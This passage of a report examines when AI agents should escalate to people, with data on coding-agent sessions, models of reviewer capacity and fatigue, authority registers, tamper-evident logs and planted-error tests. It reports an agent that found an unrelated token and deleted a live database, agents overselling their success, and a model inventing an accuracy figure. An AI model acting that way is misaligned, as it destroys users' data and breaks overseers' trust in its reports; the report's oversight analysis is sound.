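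These tests had only two possible answers and fixed costs, whereas an agent that settles a dispute may have many options. Stronger models have since overtaken all eight models, so a company can't rely on the individual thresholds. Still, the thresholds varied widely, which is a good reason to test a model's escalation behaviour before using it.

### How often agents ask in the field

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of ordinary work with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Each turn in a session consists of a user's prompt and the agent's work in response. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected it, rejected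 its work or reported that something had failed.

Anthropic studied 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to a blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

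Baumann and colleagues call the gap between the two studies surprising. The studies had different users and tasks, and Claude Code may have changed between the two periods. The studies may also have counted different things. As an example of clarification, Baumann and colleagues cite a tool that Claude Code uses to show the user a set of options. If they counted only its uses, they would have missed questions that Claude asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn.

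It can also be hard to tell whether the agent stopped or the user stopped it. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and move on to carrying it out, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' steps. The researchers count these as interruptions by the user, but a plan also gives the user a chance to object before the agent changes anything.

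SWE-chat's volunteers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software. If a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, the session may not appear in the data. A language model classified the pushback, so the pushback figure is less certain than the number of interruptions.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) cites this research for the claim that agents escalate between 1% and 3% of the time. In its simulation of software teams, the base rate of escalation per completed feature, bug fix or design change is 3% for the least capable agents and 1% for the most capable. But the 3% in SWE-chat is a share of turns, and one feature can take many turns. The average session has about 13 prompts. If Claude asks in 3% of turns, and each turn is independent, it will ask at least once in about a third of sessions of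 that length.

The simulation may therefore include too few questions, but Herbold also assumes that each one takes as much of a developer's time as building a feature, which is two hours for a mid-level developer. Choosing between two options that Claude has laid out might take a minute. More capable agents also may not escalate less, since the larger Qwen model had the higher threshold.

### Why a low rate proves little

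If four agents each handle 10,000 invoices and escalate 300, they all have a 3% escalation rate, but one could be escalating exactly the right invoices while another misses most of the ones it should escalate.

| Agent | Cases it should escalate | Cases it correctly escalates | Missed escalations | Unnecessary escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 30 | 270 | 270 |
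| C | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

Agent A has perfect judgement. Agent B is equally cautious overall, but it asks about the wrong invoices. Agent C recognises difficult cases but asks about too few of them, and agent D asks too often because its work is easy.

The accounts manager sees every unnecessary escalation but none of the missed ones, so if the company adjusts the agent only when she complains, the agent will tend to escalate less. To find missed escalations, somebody has to review invoices the agent handled alone. A random sample of 200 would cost $4,000 to review and would contain, on average, about six missed escalations by agent B and 25 by agent C.

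Anthropic found that Claude asked questions more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or failed to stop at the right moments.

Frequent corrections don't prove that an agent should have asked more questions. Suppose a developer needs two minutes to answer a question and four minutes to fix a wrong attempt. The agent should then ask only if it's less than 50% likely to be right. An agent that users correct in 46% of turns could be following this rule perfectly. Some users also don't know what they want until they see a first attempt.

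But users can only push back against mistakes they notice. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, SWE-chat's automated checks found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. A user who believes an agent's inflated account of its work has no reason to look for the problem the agent should have raised.

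How often an agent asks questions also depends on which approvals the software already requires. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, so the agent may not need to stop and ask for permission. According to Anthropic, new users let it run without these approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. If Claude asks questions in 3% of turns for both groups, the experienced users have much less protection from mistakes. They do interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many are still watching.

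Oversight may also be weakest on the tasks where Claude asks questions most often. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic found that its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

### When something blocks the task

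The tests described so far concern whether an agent should trust its own answer. An agent may also have chosen an action but be unable to carry it out, for example because of a broken connection or missing access. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a test of how programming agents handle such faults, and separates two kinds of mistake. An agent is over-persistent if it already has enough evidence that it can't get past the barrier, but keeps trying, uses up its allowed steps or attempts something unsafe. It hands over prematurely if it stops before it has that evidence, or gives up on a fault it could have repaired.

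If the bank's system rejects the invoice agent's login, the agent can reasonably try again after a minute, because the fault may be temporary. Escalating after a single timeout would waste $20. But once the bank has confirmed that the login has expired, trying again is pointless, and using the treasurer's login instead would be unsafe. The right time to escalate depends on what the agent has learned about the barrier, so a fixed limit on attempts would only approximate it.

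The researchers run the test with and without a tool for handing the task over to a person. Without it, an agent can only keep trying or give up. Comparing the two versions can show whether the tool makes agents stop at the right time or just lets them avoid difficult work.

The April 2026 deletion of the database at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, shows how much damage an over-persistent agent can do. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, based on an interview with the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, and his public post. A programming agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it ran into a credentials problem. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.

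To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it permission to delete volumes, and the volume it chose had the same name in the staging and live systems. The deletion destroyed the live database and its backup. Crane told Aquino that the incident took nine seconds. The rental businesses lost reservations, new customer sign-ups and other records.

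This was a missed escalation. Nobody had authorised the agent to delete anything, and it could have stopped as soon as its credentials failed and told Crane what was wrong. He could probably have answered in a few minutes. Looking for another token was a second warning sign, because the agent's lack of access may have meant that it had no authority to take the action.

A confidence threshold might not have prevented the deletion. If the agent had mistaken the live volume for a test copy, it could have been 99% sure that deleting it was safe. Triggers for irreversible actions and missing authority would have applied however confident it was, if software had enforced them. Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says he had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and the agent used Claude Opus 4.6, whose developer had warned against irreversible harm in its constitution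 three months earlier.

One incident can't show how often agents behave like this. In Anthropic's study, 12% of the stops that Claude Code made on its own were to request missing credentials or access, and another 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude therefore does often ask when it meets this kind of obstacle, but those cases get less publicity than the ones where an agent doesn't ask. The figures are shares of the times it stopped, so they don't show how often it worked around such an obstacle instead.

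The agent tried to delete the volume because of bad judgement. It succeeded because the token allowed far more than the task required, the hosting provider's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the same command could destroy both the data and the backup. A narrower token would have made the attempt fail with an error message. Even if this agent had shown better judgement and left the token alone, the next agent or a thief could still have used it.

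An agent that is looking for a way past an obstacle may try one access token after another until one works. Its judgement and its permissions are therefore not independent safeguards, and multiplying their chances of failure can understate the risk. If one obstacle in 1,000 leads an agent to attempt something destructive, and one token in 100 would allow it, multiplying gives a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident, but the chance is higher if the agent tries several tokens. Staff could leave the treasurer's password in a shared folder for years without misusing it, but an invoice agent could find it as soon as its own login fails.

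## How many escalations managers can handle

An escalation threshold determines which cases are worth a review, but a manager also needs time to do the reviews. If the accounts manager's time costs $60 an hour, a $20 review takes 20 minutes, and she could complete 480 a month if she did nothing else for 160 hours. An agent that escalated 5% of the 10,000 invoices would send her 500.

### Routine problems and exceptions

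The economist Luis Garicano introduced the standard model of this problem, the knowledge hierarchy, in 2000. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains that an expert can reuse knowledge but has limited hours. A firm can save those hours by having workers learn to solve common problems and pass on only the exceptions, which costs less than teaching everyone everything.

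Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version with two layers. A worker solves a share z of problems alone and takes the rest to an expert. Each question takes up h of the expert's time, where 1 is the time a worker spends on a problem. With n workers, the questions fill the expert's time when hn(1 − z) = 1, so one expert can support

n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

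If h is 0.1, an expert can support 200 AI agents that solve 95% of their cases. If the agents solve 99%, the expert can support 1,000, because each agent sends one fifth as many questions.

These figures are easy to misread because h depends on how fast the agent works. If an agent processes one invoice a minute and a manager needs 20 minutes to answer each of its questions, h is 20, not 0.1. The manager can then support only one agent at 95% and five at 99%. For fast agents, counting cases makes more sense than counting agents.

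The formula also assumes that the expert is busy every minute, which works only if questions arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from escalation to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals). The accounts manager can review 24 invoices in an eight-hour day. If 12 arrive, each takes 40 minutes on average, including the review. If 20 arrive, each takes two hours, and if 23 arrive, a whole working day. A company that wants decisions within two hours on average can therefore use only five sixths of her capacity, which reduces the number of agents from 200 to about 167.

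Agents that depend on one another's work also need coordinating. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) treats coordination as a separate limit on firm size. In its example, output per worker is highest with 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers, where y measures how well the firm's members, human or AI, work together. The best size is six when y is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. Making members better at their own tasks raises output but doesn't change the best size.

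### Errors the agent doesn't notice

In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem, but an AI agent may not. The table shows how the 200-agent result changes if an agent that is right 95% of the time overlooks some of its failures or escalates some cases it got right.

| What the agent escalates | Escalations per 10,000 invoices | Agents per expert | Errors nobody reviews |
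|---|---|---|---|
| All its failures | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| 60% of its failures | 300 | 333 | 200 |
| 60% of its failures and 5% of its correct cases | 775 | 129 | 200 |
| Nothing | 0 | No limit | 500 |

An expert can support more agents in the second row than in the first only because those in the second row are worse at noticing their mistakes. The 200 errors that nobody reviews would cost the invoice company $400,000 a month.

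If the company can't tell which cases have gone wrong, an expert has to check them all. If a check takes 0.05 of the expert's time and correcting an error takes another 0.1, one expert can support 18 agents at 95% accuracy and just under 20 at 99%. Improving the agent's accuracy hardly helps, because the expert spends most of the time checking work that was right.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of checking to the knowledge hierarchy. An AI does some of the junior workers' tasks, and the workers check everything it produces and redo what is wrong. In one illustration, checking an answer takes 40% as long as doing the task by hand, and redoing a wrong answer takes 80% as long. If 20% of the AI's answers are wrong, each task it takes over still needs, on average, 56% of the original labour.

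With the other values in that illustration, the firm has 3.4 junior workers per expert before it adopts AI. The ratio falls to about 3.3 when the AI does 30% of the tasks, because the firm needs fewer juniors but almost as many experts. It rises to 6.5 when the AI does 80%, because the firm then hires juniors who know enough to check difficult work and so seldom need an expert. Xu and colleagues therefore advise firms not to remove senior staff in advance. Their model assumes that a worker with enough knowledge catches every AI error.

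People may not be good at checking an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 participants supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed silent defects because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong in that case.

How much review an agent needs also depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which accuracy doesn't measure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each system stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated how many low-confidence answers would have to go to a clinician for the combined result to reach 76% accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2%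 of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the selection method found no safe cut-off for it other than reviewing every case.

No clinicians took part, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. The arrangement for Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, while the one for GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%. If an agent is good at spotting its own errors, the company can therefore meet its target with less accurate reviewers, such as tired ones.

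### Who gains when AI may work alone

Ide and Talamàs use the hierarchy to compare AI agents that can do the work themselves with AI that can only advise a human worker. In both cases, they assume that every AI agent has the same knowledge, that there is more computing power than people can use, and that there are always more problems to work on.

Output is higher when the AI is allowed to work on problems alone, because this uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle. An AI that can only advise has nothing to do unless there is a person to advise.

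But different people gain. Someone who can solve no problems alone benefits most from AI that only advises, because it helps with the work without competing for it. Suppose the AI solves 85% of problems, a solved problem is worth 1, and h is 0.5. The computing power would otherwise sit idle, so the advice is free and this person earns 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, a firm must pay what the AI could have earned elsewhere, and the person's wage falls to 0.425.

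The most knowledgeable people generally prefer AI that can work alone, because they can supervise many agents and spend their time on problems the agents can't solve. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's are worse off. AI whose knowledge only matches an ordinary worker's tends to move people from routine work into solving exceptions, while AI whose knowledge matches an expert's moves some of the weaker experts back into routine work.

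A better agent lets each expert support more agents, but it doesn't make the expert's time more valuable. When h is 0.1, an expert can handle 10 escalations in the time a worker spends on one problem. If she can solve every problem, she adds 10 solved problems in that time, whether she supports 200 agents that each fail 5% of the time or 1,000 that each fail 1%. If she can solve only 99% of all problems, she adds 8 when the agents solve 95% and 5 when they solve 98%.

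The finding about output depends on failures costing nothing. An unsolved problem produces zero in the model, but a wrong payment loses the company $2,000. If a correct decision were worth $100, an agent that was right 95% of the time would lose an average of $5 per case by working alone, so the company would do better to leave it idle.

In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, Garicano (2025) considers a case where computing power is so plentiful that problems to solve become scarce. AI that can work alone would then replace everyone who knows less than it does, while AI that can only advise would narrow wage gaps. The choice about autonomy would matter more than in the main model, where even a very capable AI still works with people.

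### A reviewer who tires

The span formula assumes that the expert's last answer of the day is as good as the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

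Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates such a reviewer. A program gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Simple rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the others. The agent may carry out actions that score below a threshold, and the program escalates the rest. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

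r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, 60% reliable by the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, choosing many that were ambiguous or disguised. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. In the simulation, a dangerous action gets through if the program doesn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approves it.

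| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating everything is always worse than escalating somewhat less. Turan says this follows from the assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about people. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, so spreading 125 actions over a week might produce a different result. The Zhejiang lender's loan officers provide some real evidence of the same tendency, since they improved on the AI's decisions less at peak hours.

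Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-bound reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three roles played by one model are a poor substitute for three people, but a company's managers could well differ in the same way, and a case's outcome would then depend partly on who reviewed it.

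If fatigue from a heavy load cuts the manager's accuracy from 98% to 94%, the escalation threshold for the invoices falls from 97% to 93%. When the agent has a 95% chance of handling an invoice correctly, acting has an expected cost of $100. Escalating, including $20 for the manager's review, has an expected cost of $60 if she is fresh and $140 if she is tired.

The effect on a month's work can be large. Suppose the agent is 80% likely to be right about each of 300 invoices, 95% likely to be right about each of another 400, and almost certain to be right about the rest. The manager is right 98% of the time if she reviews up to 300 invoices a month, but each further review lowers her accuracy on all of them by 0.01 percentage points, so her accuracy falls to 94% if she reviews 700.

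| Invoices escalated | Cost of reviews | Expected errors among the 700 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 80 | $160,000 |
| The 300 most doubtful | $6,000 | 26 | $58,000 |
| All 700 | $14,000 | 42 | $98,000 |

A company that ignored fatigue would expect the last option to cost only $42,000 and would choose it.

Recalculating the threshold from the manager's current accuracy isn't enough to avoid this mistake. After 300 reviews she is still right 98% of the time, so the threshold is still 97% and the agent should apparently escalate the next invoice. That review would gain $40 after its cost. But it would also make her slightly less accurate on the other 300, which costs $60. If N is the number of reviews and g is the accuracy she loses with each additional one, the agent should escalate only when its probability of being right is below

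q − c/L − Ng.

Here the last term is 0.03, which lowers the threshold from 97% to 94%.

### Getting more from the same attention

Much of the saving in this example comes from choosing the right 300 invoices. If the agent picked 300 of the 700 at random, the total would be about $109,000 instead of $58,000. But the ranking is only as good as the agent's estimates, and an invoice the agent is wrongly confident about will stay at the bottom of the list. The company could look for such mistakes by using 30 of the 300 reviews on invoices drawn at random. That would leave 30 doubtful invoices unreviewed, at an expected cost of $10,800.

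Batching saves time when many cases raise the same question. If 15 of the 20 minutes go on reading a haulier's contract, the manager needs 800 minutes to review 40 of its invoices one at a time and 215 minutes to review them together. But one misreading of the contract can lead to 40 wrong payments. An unusual invoice is also easier to miss among similar ones, and monotony tires people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, which conflicts with batching.

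The same paper advises matching cases to reviewers' expertise. A freight specialist may be faster and more accurate on a disputed surcharge than the accounts manager. But specialists can't easily cover for each other. If two people can each review 24 cases a day and 40 arrive, together they can clear them all. But if 30 of the 40 concern freight and only one of the two may decide those, six have to wait. A specialist may also have an interest in the outcome, as the warehouse supervisor does, so the paper advises against assigning review to anyone who benefits from an approval.

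A company can relieve an overloaded manager by hiring a second one. Each could then review 350 of the 700 invoices and be right 97.5% of the time. The total cost would fall to $49,000, which is $9,000 less than the best that one manager can achieve, provided the second has useful work for the rest of the month. But the new manager has to know enough to judge the cases, and a company that has stopped training junior staff may not have anyone suitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a firm can expand its agents' work by buying more computing power, while human oversight grows much more slowly. If the company doubles the number of invoices its agent handles, it will need two more managers.

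A second AI could check the agent's work first and send the manager only what looks wrong. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), AI critics that reviewed another AI's code and charts had a catch rate of 87.8% in the first loop of checks. About 7% of sessions still ended in errors that the paper considers beyond automated checking, such as when the system correctly did what the user had mistakenly asked for. The paper argues for critics that look for different kinds of error, but its figures only weakly support this, since the code critic was involved in 385 of the 392 sessions that needed correction and the chart critic in only seven.

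The main danger is that both AIs make the same mistakes. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that a model checking its own work can't detect errors it makes consistently. Suppose the invoice agent makes 250 errors a month and the second AI catches 80% of them, leaving 50. If 100 of the errors are ones the second AI would also make, it catches only 80% of the other 150, which is 120, and leaves 130. The manager would also receive 80 fewer cases, so the worse checker would appear to save her more time.

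### When capacity becomes an excuse

Lowering the escalation threshold has no immediate cost, while hiring and training reviewers is slow and expensive, so a company can use reviewer fatigue to justify reviewing too little. In the invoice example, 300 reviews are best only because there is one manager and she tires. If the company could keep her accuracy at 98% for all 700 reviews, it would save $16,000 a month. Anyone who lowers a threshold because of workload should have to state that figure, so that whoever sets the staffing budget can see what the shortage costs.

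When many agents need help at once, they can overload the people who respond, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses came late, which added to the congestion. Staffing for an average day would not have helped, because the same event prompted all the requests.

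Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could "navigate more decisively". This may be the right fix, since the company says the confirmation checks date from its early deployment and the cars could already handle a dark signal. But Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On his view, reducing the cars' confirmation requests would leave part of the problem unsolved.

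Waymo also paused its service in the area during the outage. Most companies can do something similar when reviews fall behind, by slowing the agent down instead of letting it decide more. The invoice agent could stop taking on disputed deliveries once 50 cases were waiting, and continue to pay matched invoices. Slowing down is especially important for cases that the agent escalates because it lacks the authority to decide, such as a change of bank details. The manager must still decide these cases herself, and a long queue makes her less accurate.

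## Records and tests that show who decided

A company can't tell whether an agent stays within its authority until somebody writes down what that authority is. Zeltser (2026) points out in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* that a team without such a record has to work out what its AI may do from tool settings, operating manuals and the memory of whoever set it up. At the invoice company, where the IT department copied a senior clerk's profile, the settings would show that the agent can pay any supplier up to $50,000, but not that the company meant it to stop at $5,000.

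### An entry in the register of grants

Zeltser's matrix is a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the AI may take each kind of action, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or undo its actions, what harm remains possible, and which events or date should prompt a review of the decision. Zeltser wrote it for security teams. An agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can destroy a legitimate message, so reading and deleting need separate levels of independence. The same columns would suit an agent that pays invoices. Many teams have no such record. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security work as informal, with no policy.

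Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes a similar record from the World Economic Forum, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile lists an agent's permitted actions, the contexts and conditions in which it may take them, and who oversees it. Each profile belongs to one deployment, so the same software could pay packaging invoices under one profile and construction claims under a stricter one. Agents that work together count as a single system, because otherwise three agents that may each pay $5,000 could together pay a $15,000 bill that none may pay alone.

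Duet's example of an agent without clear limits is Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm as an experiment by the startup Andon Labs. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. A grant that only allowed it to order supplies would have permitted this, so the grant also needed a spending limit and a condition, such as that an ingredient must appear in a recipe on the current menu.

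An entry for the invoice agent could combine the two records and add the evidence behind the decision.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3, valid from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Agent | The invoice agent, under its own user account, with the model and instructions tested in November 2026 |
| What it may do alone | Pay an invoice that matches the order and the delivery record; refuse an exact duplicate |
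| Limits | $5,000 per invoice, $20,000 per supplier per month, 600 payments a day, accounts already on file |
| What it may never do | Change bank details, use instant transfers, or pay an account it added itself |
| Escalation triggers | New bank details; a supplier's first invoice; a mismatch in amount or quantity; conflicting instructions; an expected loss above $20, using the agent's own estimate of its accuracy |
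| Who decides escalated cases | The accounts manager, or the finance director in her absence |
| Last chance to stop a payment | Payments leave at 6 p.m., and the accounts manager can stop any of them before then |
| Accountable person | The accounts manager, by name, who may suspend the agent at any time |
| Granted by | The finance director |
| Evidence relied on | 750 past matched invoices, drawn at random, all of which the agent handled correctly |
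| Remaining risk | A wrong price that appears in the order, the delivery record and the invoice; the monthly limit caps the loss from one supplier |
| What reopens the decision | A new model, new instructions, new payment software, or any wrong payment above $2,000 |

The $5,000 limit is based on the evidence. As a later calculation shows, 750 random cases with no errors suggest an error rate below about 0.4%. At that rate, the earlier rule for money limits gives $20/0.004, or $5,000, if the manager is always right. A future finance director who finds the limit too low can see what it would take to justify a higher one. She can also see that the evidence concerns one model, so it doesn't automatically apply if the software supplier switches to another.

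When the grant expires on 1 July, the agent loses its permission to pay, and every invoice goes to a manager who can review about 480 a month. The company therefore has to start the renewal well before June, or people will extend the grant in a hurry without examining it.

Naming an accountable person can also be unfair. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) warns that when a person's approval is only a formality, others may hold her responsible for results she couldn't meaningfully control. The accounts manager can't prevent every wrong payment among 10,000. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for what she can do, which is answer escalations, make sure the checks take place and suspend the agent when the checks go badly.

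### Enforcing the grant in software

A prompt influences what an agent tries to do, but software permissions determine whether it can do it. The founder of PocketOS had put safety rules in the project's settings, but the access token that his programming agent found still allowed it to delete the live database. Zeltser therefore wants permission settings to enforce every row of the matrix, with a manual check where no such settings exist.

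Some lines of the invoice agent's entry are easy to enforce. The payment system can block any payment above $5,000 from the agent's account, the supplier file can be read-only, and the agent's login can stop working on 30 June. The monthly limit needs a counter that adds up payments to each supplier, including those made by other agents.

The matching condition is harder because the agent in effect enforces its own limit if it fills in a field marked "matched" and the payment system checks only that field. Separate software should compare the order, the delivery record and the invoice. No ordinary program can recognise every pair of conflicting instructions, so the trigger for such conflicts depends on the agent's judgement. The register should mark it as such so that the company knows which lines need the most testing.

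An auditor should also try to break the limits. On a test copy of the system, they could log in as the agent and try to pay $5,001, edit an account number, pay one supplier $20,001 in small amounts, and pay an invoice after the expiry date. Every attempt should fail. The auditor should also list everything the agent's account can do and compare the list with the register, because testing only the forbidden actions would miss a permission nobody had thought of, such as the right to create new user accounts.

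### What a log must contain

Suppose the company discovers in March that it paid the same $3,200 invoice twice in January. The table lists what an investigator would want to know and what they might find in a good log.

| Question | What the log must record | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have the right to pay? | The agent's identity, its model and the version of the grant | Version 3 allowed it to pay matched invoices of this size |
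| What information did it have? | The documents and records as they stood at the time | The ledger already listed the first payment |
| How confident was it? | Its estimate before it acted | 99.9% |
| Did a trigger fire? | The result of every trigger, including those that didn't fire | The duplicate check ran but found nothing, because the supplier had added a hyphen to the invoice number |
| Who reviewed the payment? | The reviewer's name, what she opened and for how long | Nobody |
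| What did the review change? | The proposal, the final decision and the instruction to the bank | Nothing, as the agent's proposal went straight to the bank |

Here the company should fix the duplicate check. If the first payment had not yet reached the ledger, the fix would be to update the ledger sooner. If the trigger had fired and the accounts manager had approved the payment in four seconds, a better duplicate check would not have helped. The investigator could not tell which of these had happened from a log that recorded only "paid, 14 January".

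The log should include triggers that were checked but didn't fire, even if this seems wasteful, because without those entries nobody can distinguish a check that found nothing from a check that never ran. It should also include a copy of what the agent saw, or a version number that leads to one. A link to the supplier's file isn't enough, because someone may edit the file later.

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked companies in October 2026. The ICO asked for evidence about logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, records that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and logging for decisions made in several stages. Logging across stages matters when, for example, one agent reads an invoice, a second checks it for fraud and a third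 pays it. Even if each agent keeps a perfect log, an investigator needs a shared case number to connect the three logs.

A company can make tampering with the log evident by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an entry, its code and every code after it will no longer match. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should send the latest one to an outside auditor every day. The codes protect only entries that exist, and an agent that writes its own log can leave something out, so the software that carries out a payment should write the entry.

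### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A language model has no reliable record of the calculation that led to its choice. If an investigator asks an agent why it paid an invoice twice, the agent will compose an explanation, probably a plausible one, from the documents and messages available to it, much as an outsider would. Even reasoning that the agent wrote before acting can leave out what determined the decision.

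For example, the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to escalate made up its accuracy figure when the prompt gave none. Its reasoning contained a careful comparison of costs, with nothing to indicate that the main number was invented.

A company can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose an agent says it paid an invoice because the delivery note confirmed 100 crates. An investigator reruns the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent pays every time with the note and 19 times without it, the note made little difference. The reruns must otherwise use the same model, instructions and documents as the original case, which is another reason to log them.

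Explanations are still worth keeping. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, Singapore's guidance recommends logging agents' planning and reasoning so that people can verify it. If the reasoning mentions an instruction in a supplier's email, the investigator knows where to look next. But an explanation on the approval screen doesn't guarantee a better review. Zheng and colleagues report that neither explanations nor confidence scores have reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

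### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

Once the log is in place, the company can check whether its managers have real authority over the cases they formally decide. Zheng and colleagues consider approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. Some failures are visible on the approval screen itself, such as when a manager can approve with one click but must fill in a long form to refuse.

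The number of overrides is the easiest thing to count and one of the hardest to interpret. Let w be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, s the share of those that the manager catches, and f the share of correct proposals that she overrides by mistake. The override rate is then

ws + (1 − w)f.

In each row below, the manager reviews 1,000 proposed payments and overrides 10.

| Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals she catches | Correct proposals she overrides | Wrong payments that go through | Loss from wrong payments |
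|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | $80,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | $180,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | $20,000 |

A 1% override rate could therefore mean that both the agent and the manager are excellent, that neither is much good, or that the manager overrules the agent only when the agent is right. A target for overrides would make matters worse, since a manager who had to override 3% of payments could pick them at random.

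Planted errors can separate these possibilities because they measure s directly. The company puts wrong proposals among the real ones, as researchers did in the experiment on calling AI an employee, and sets the payment system to block any that the manager approves. If she catches 24 out of 30, her catch rate is 80%, and with 10 overrides the agent made about 12 or 13 wrong proposals. If she catches only six, the agent made about 50. Both estimates assume that all her overrides were correct, which the company can check by reviewing them.

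If a manager catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 61% to 92%. That is precise enough to tell whether she is reading the documents, but not whether she improved from 80% to 85% after training. The test may also overstate her catch rate if planted errors are more common than real ones, because people may look harder when they expect to find something. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a manager could catch an invoice for 10,000 crates instead of 100 and still miss a changed digit in an account number.

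Planted errors can also test the agent. The company submits a false invoice at the start of the process and checks whether the agent escalates it. To test the manager, the company has to put an incorrect proposal directly in front of her, because the agent might catch an error planted earlier. A company that runs only the first test could credit its manager with catching errors that the agent caught.

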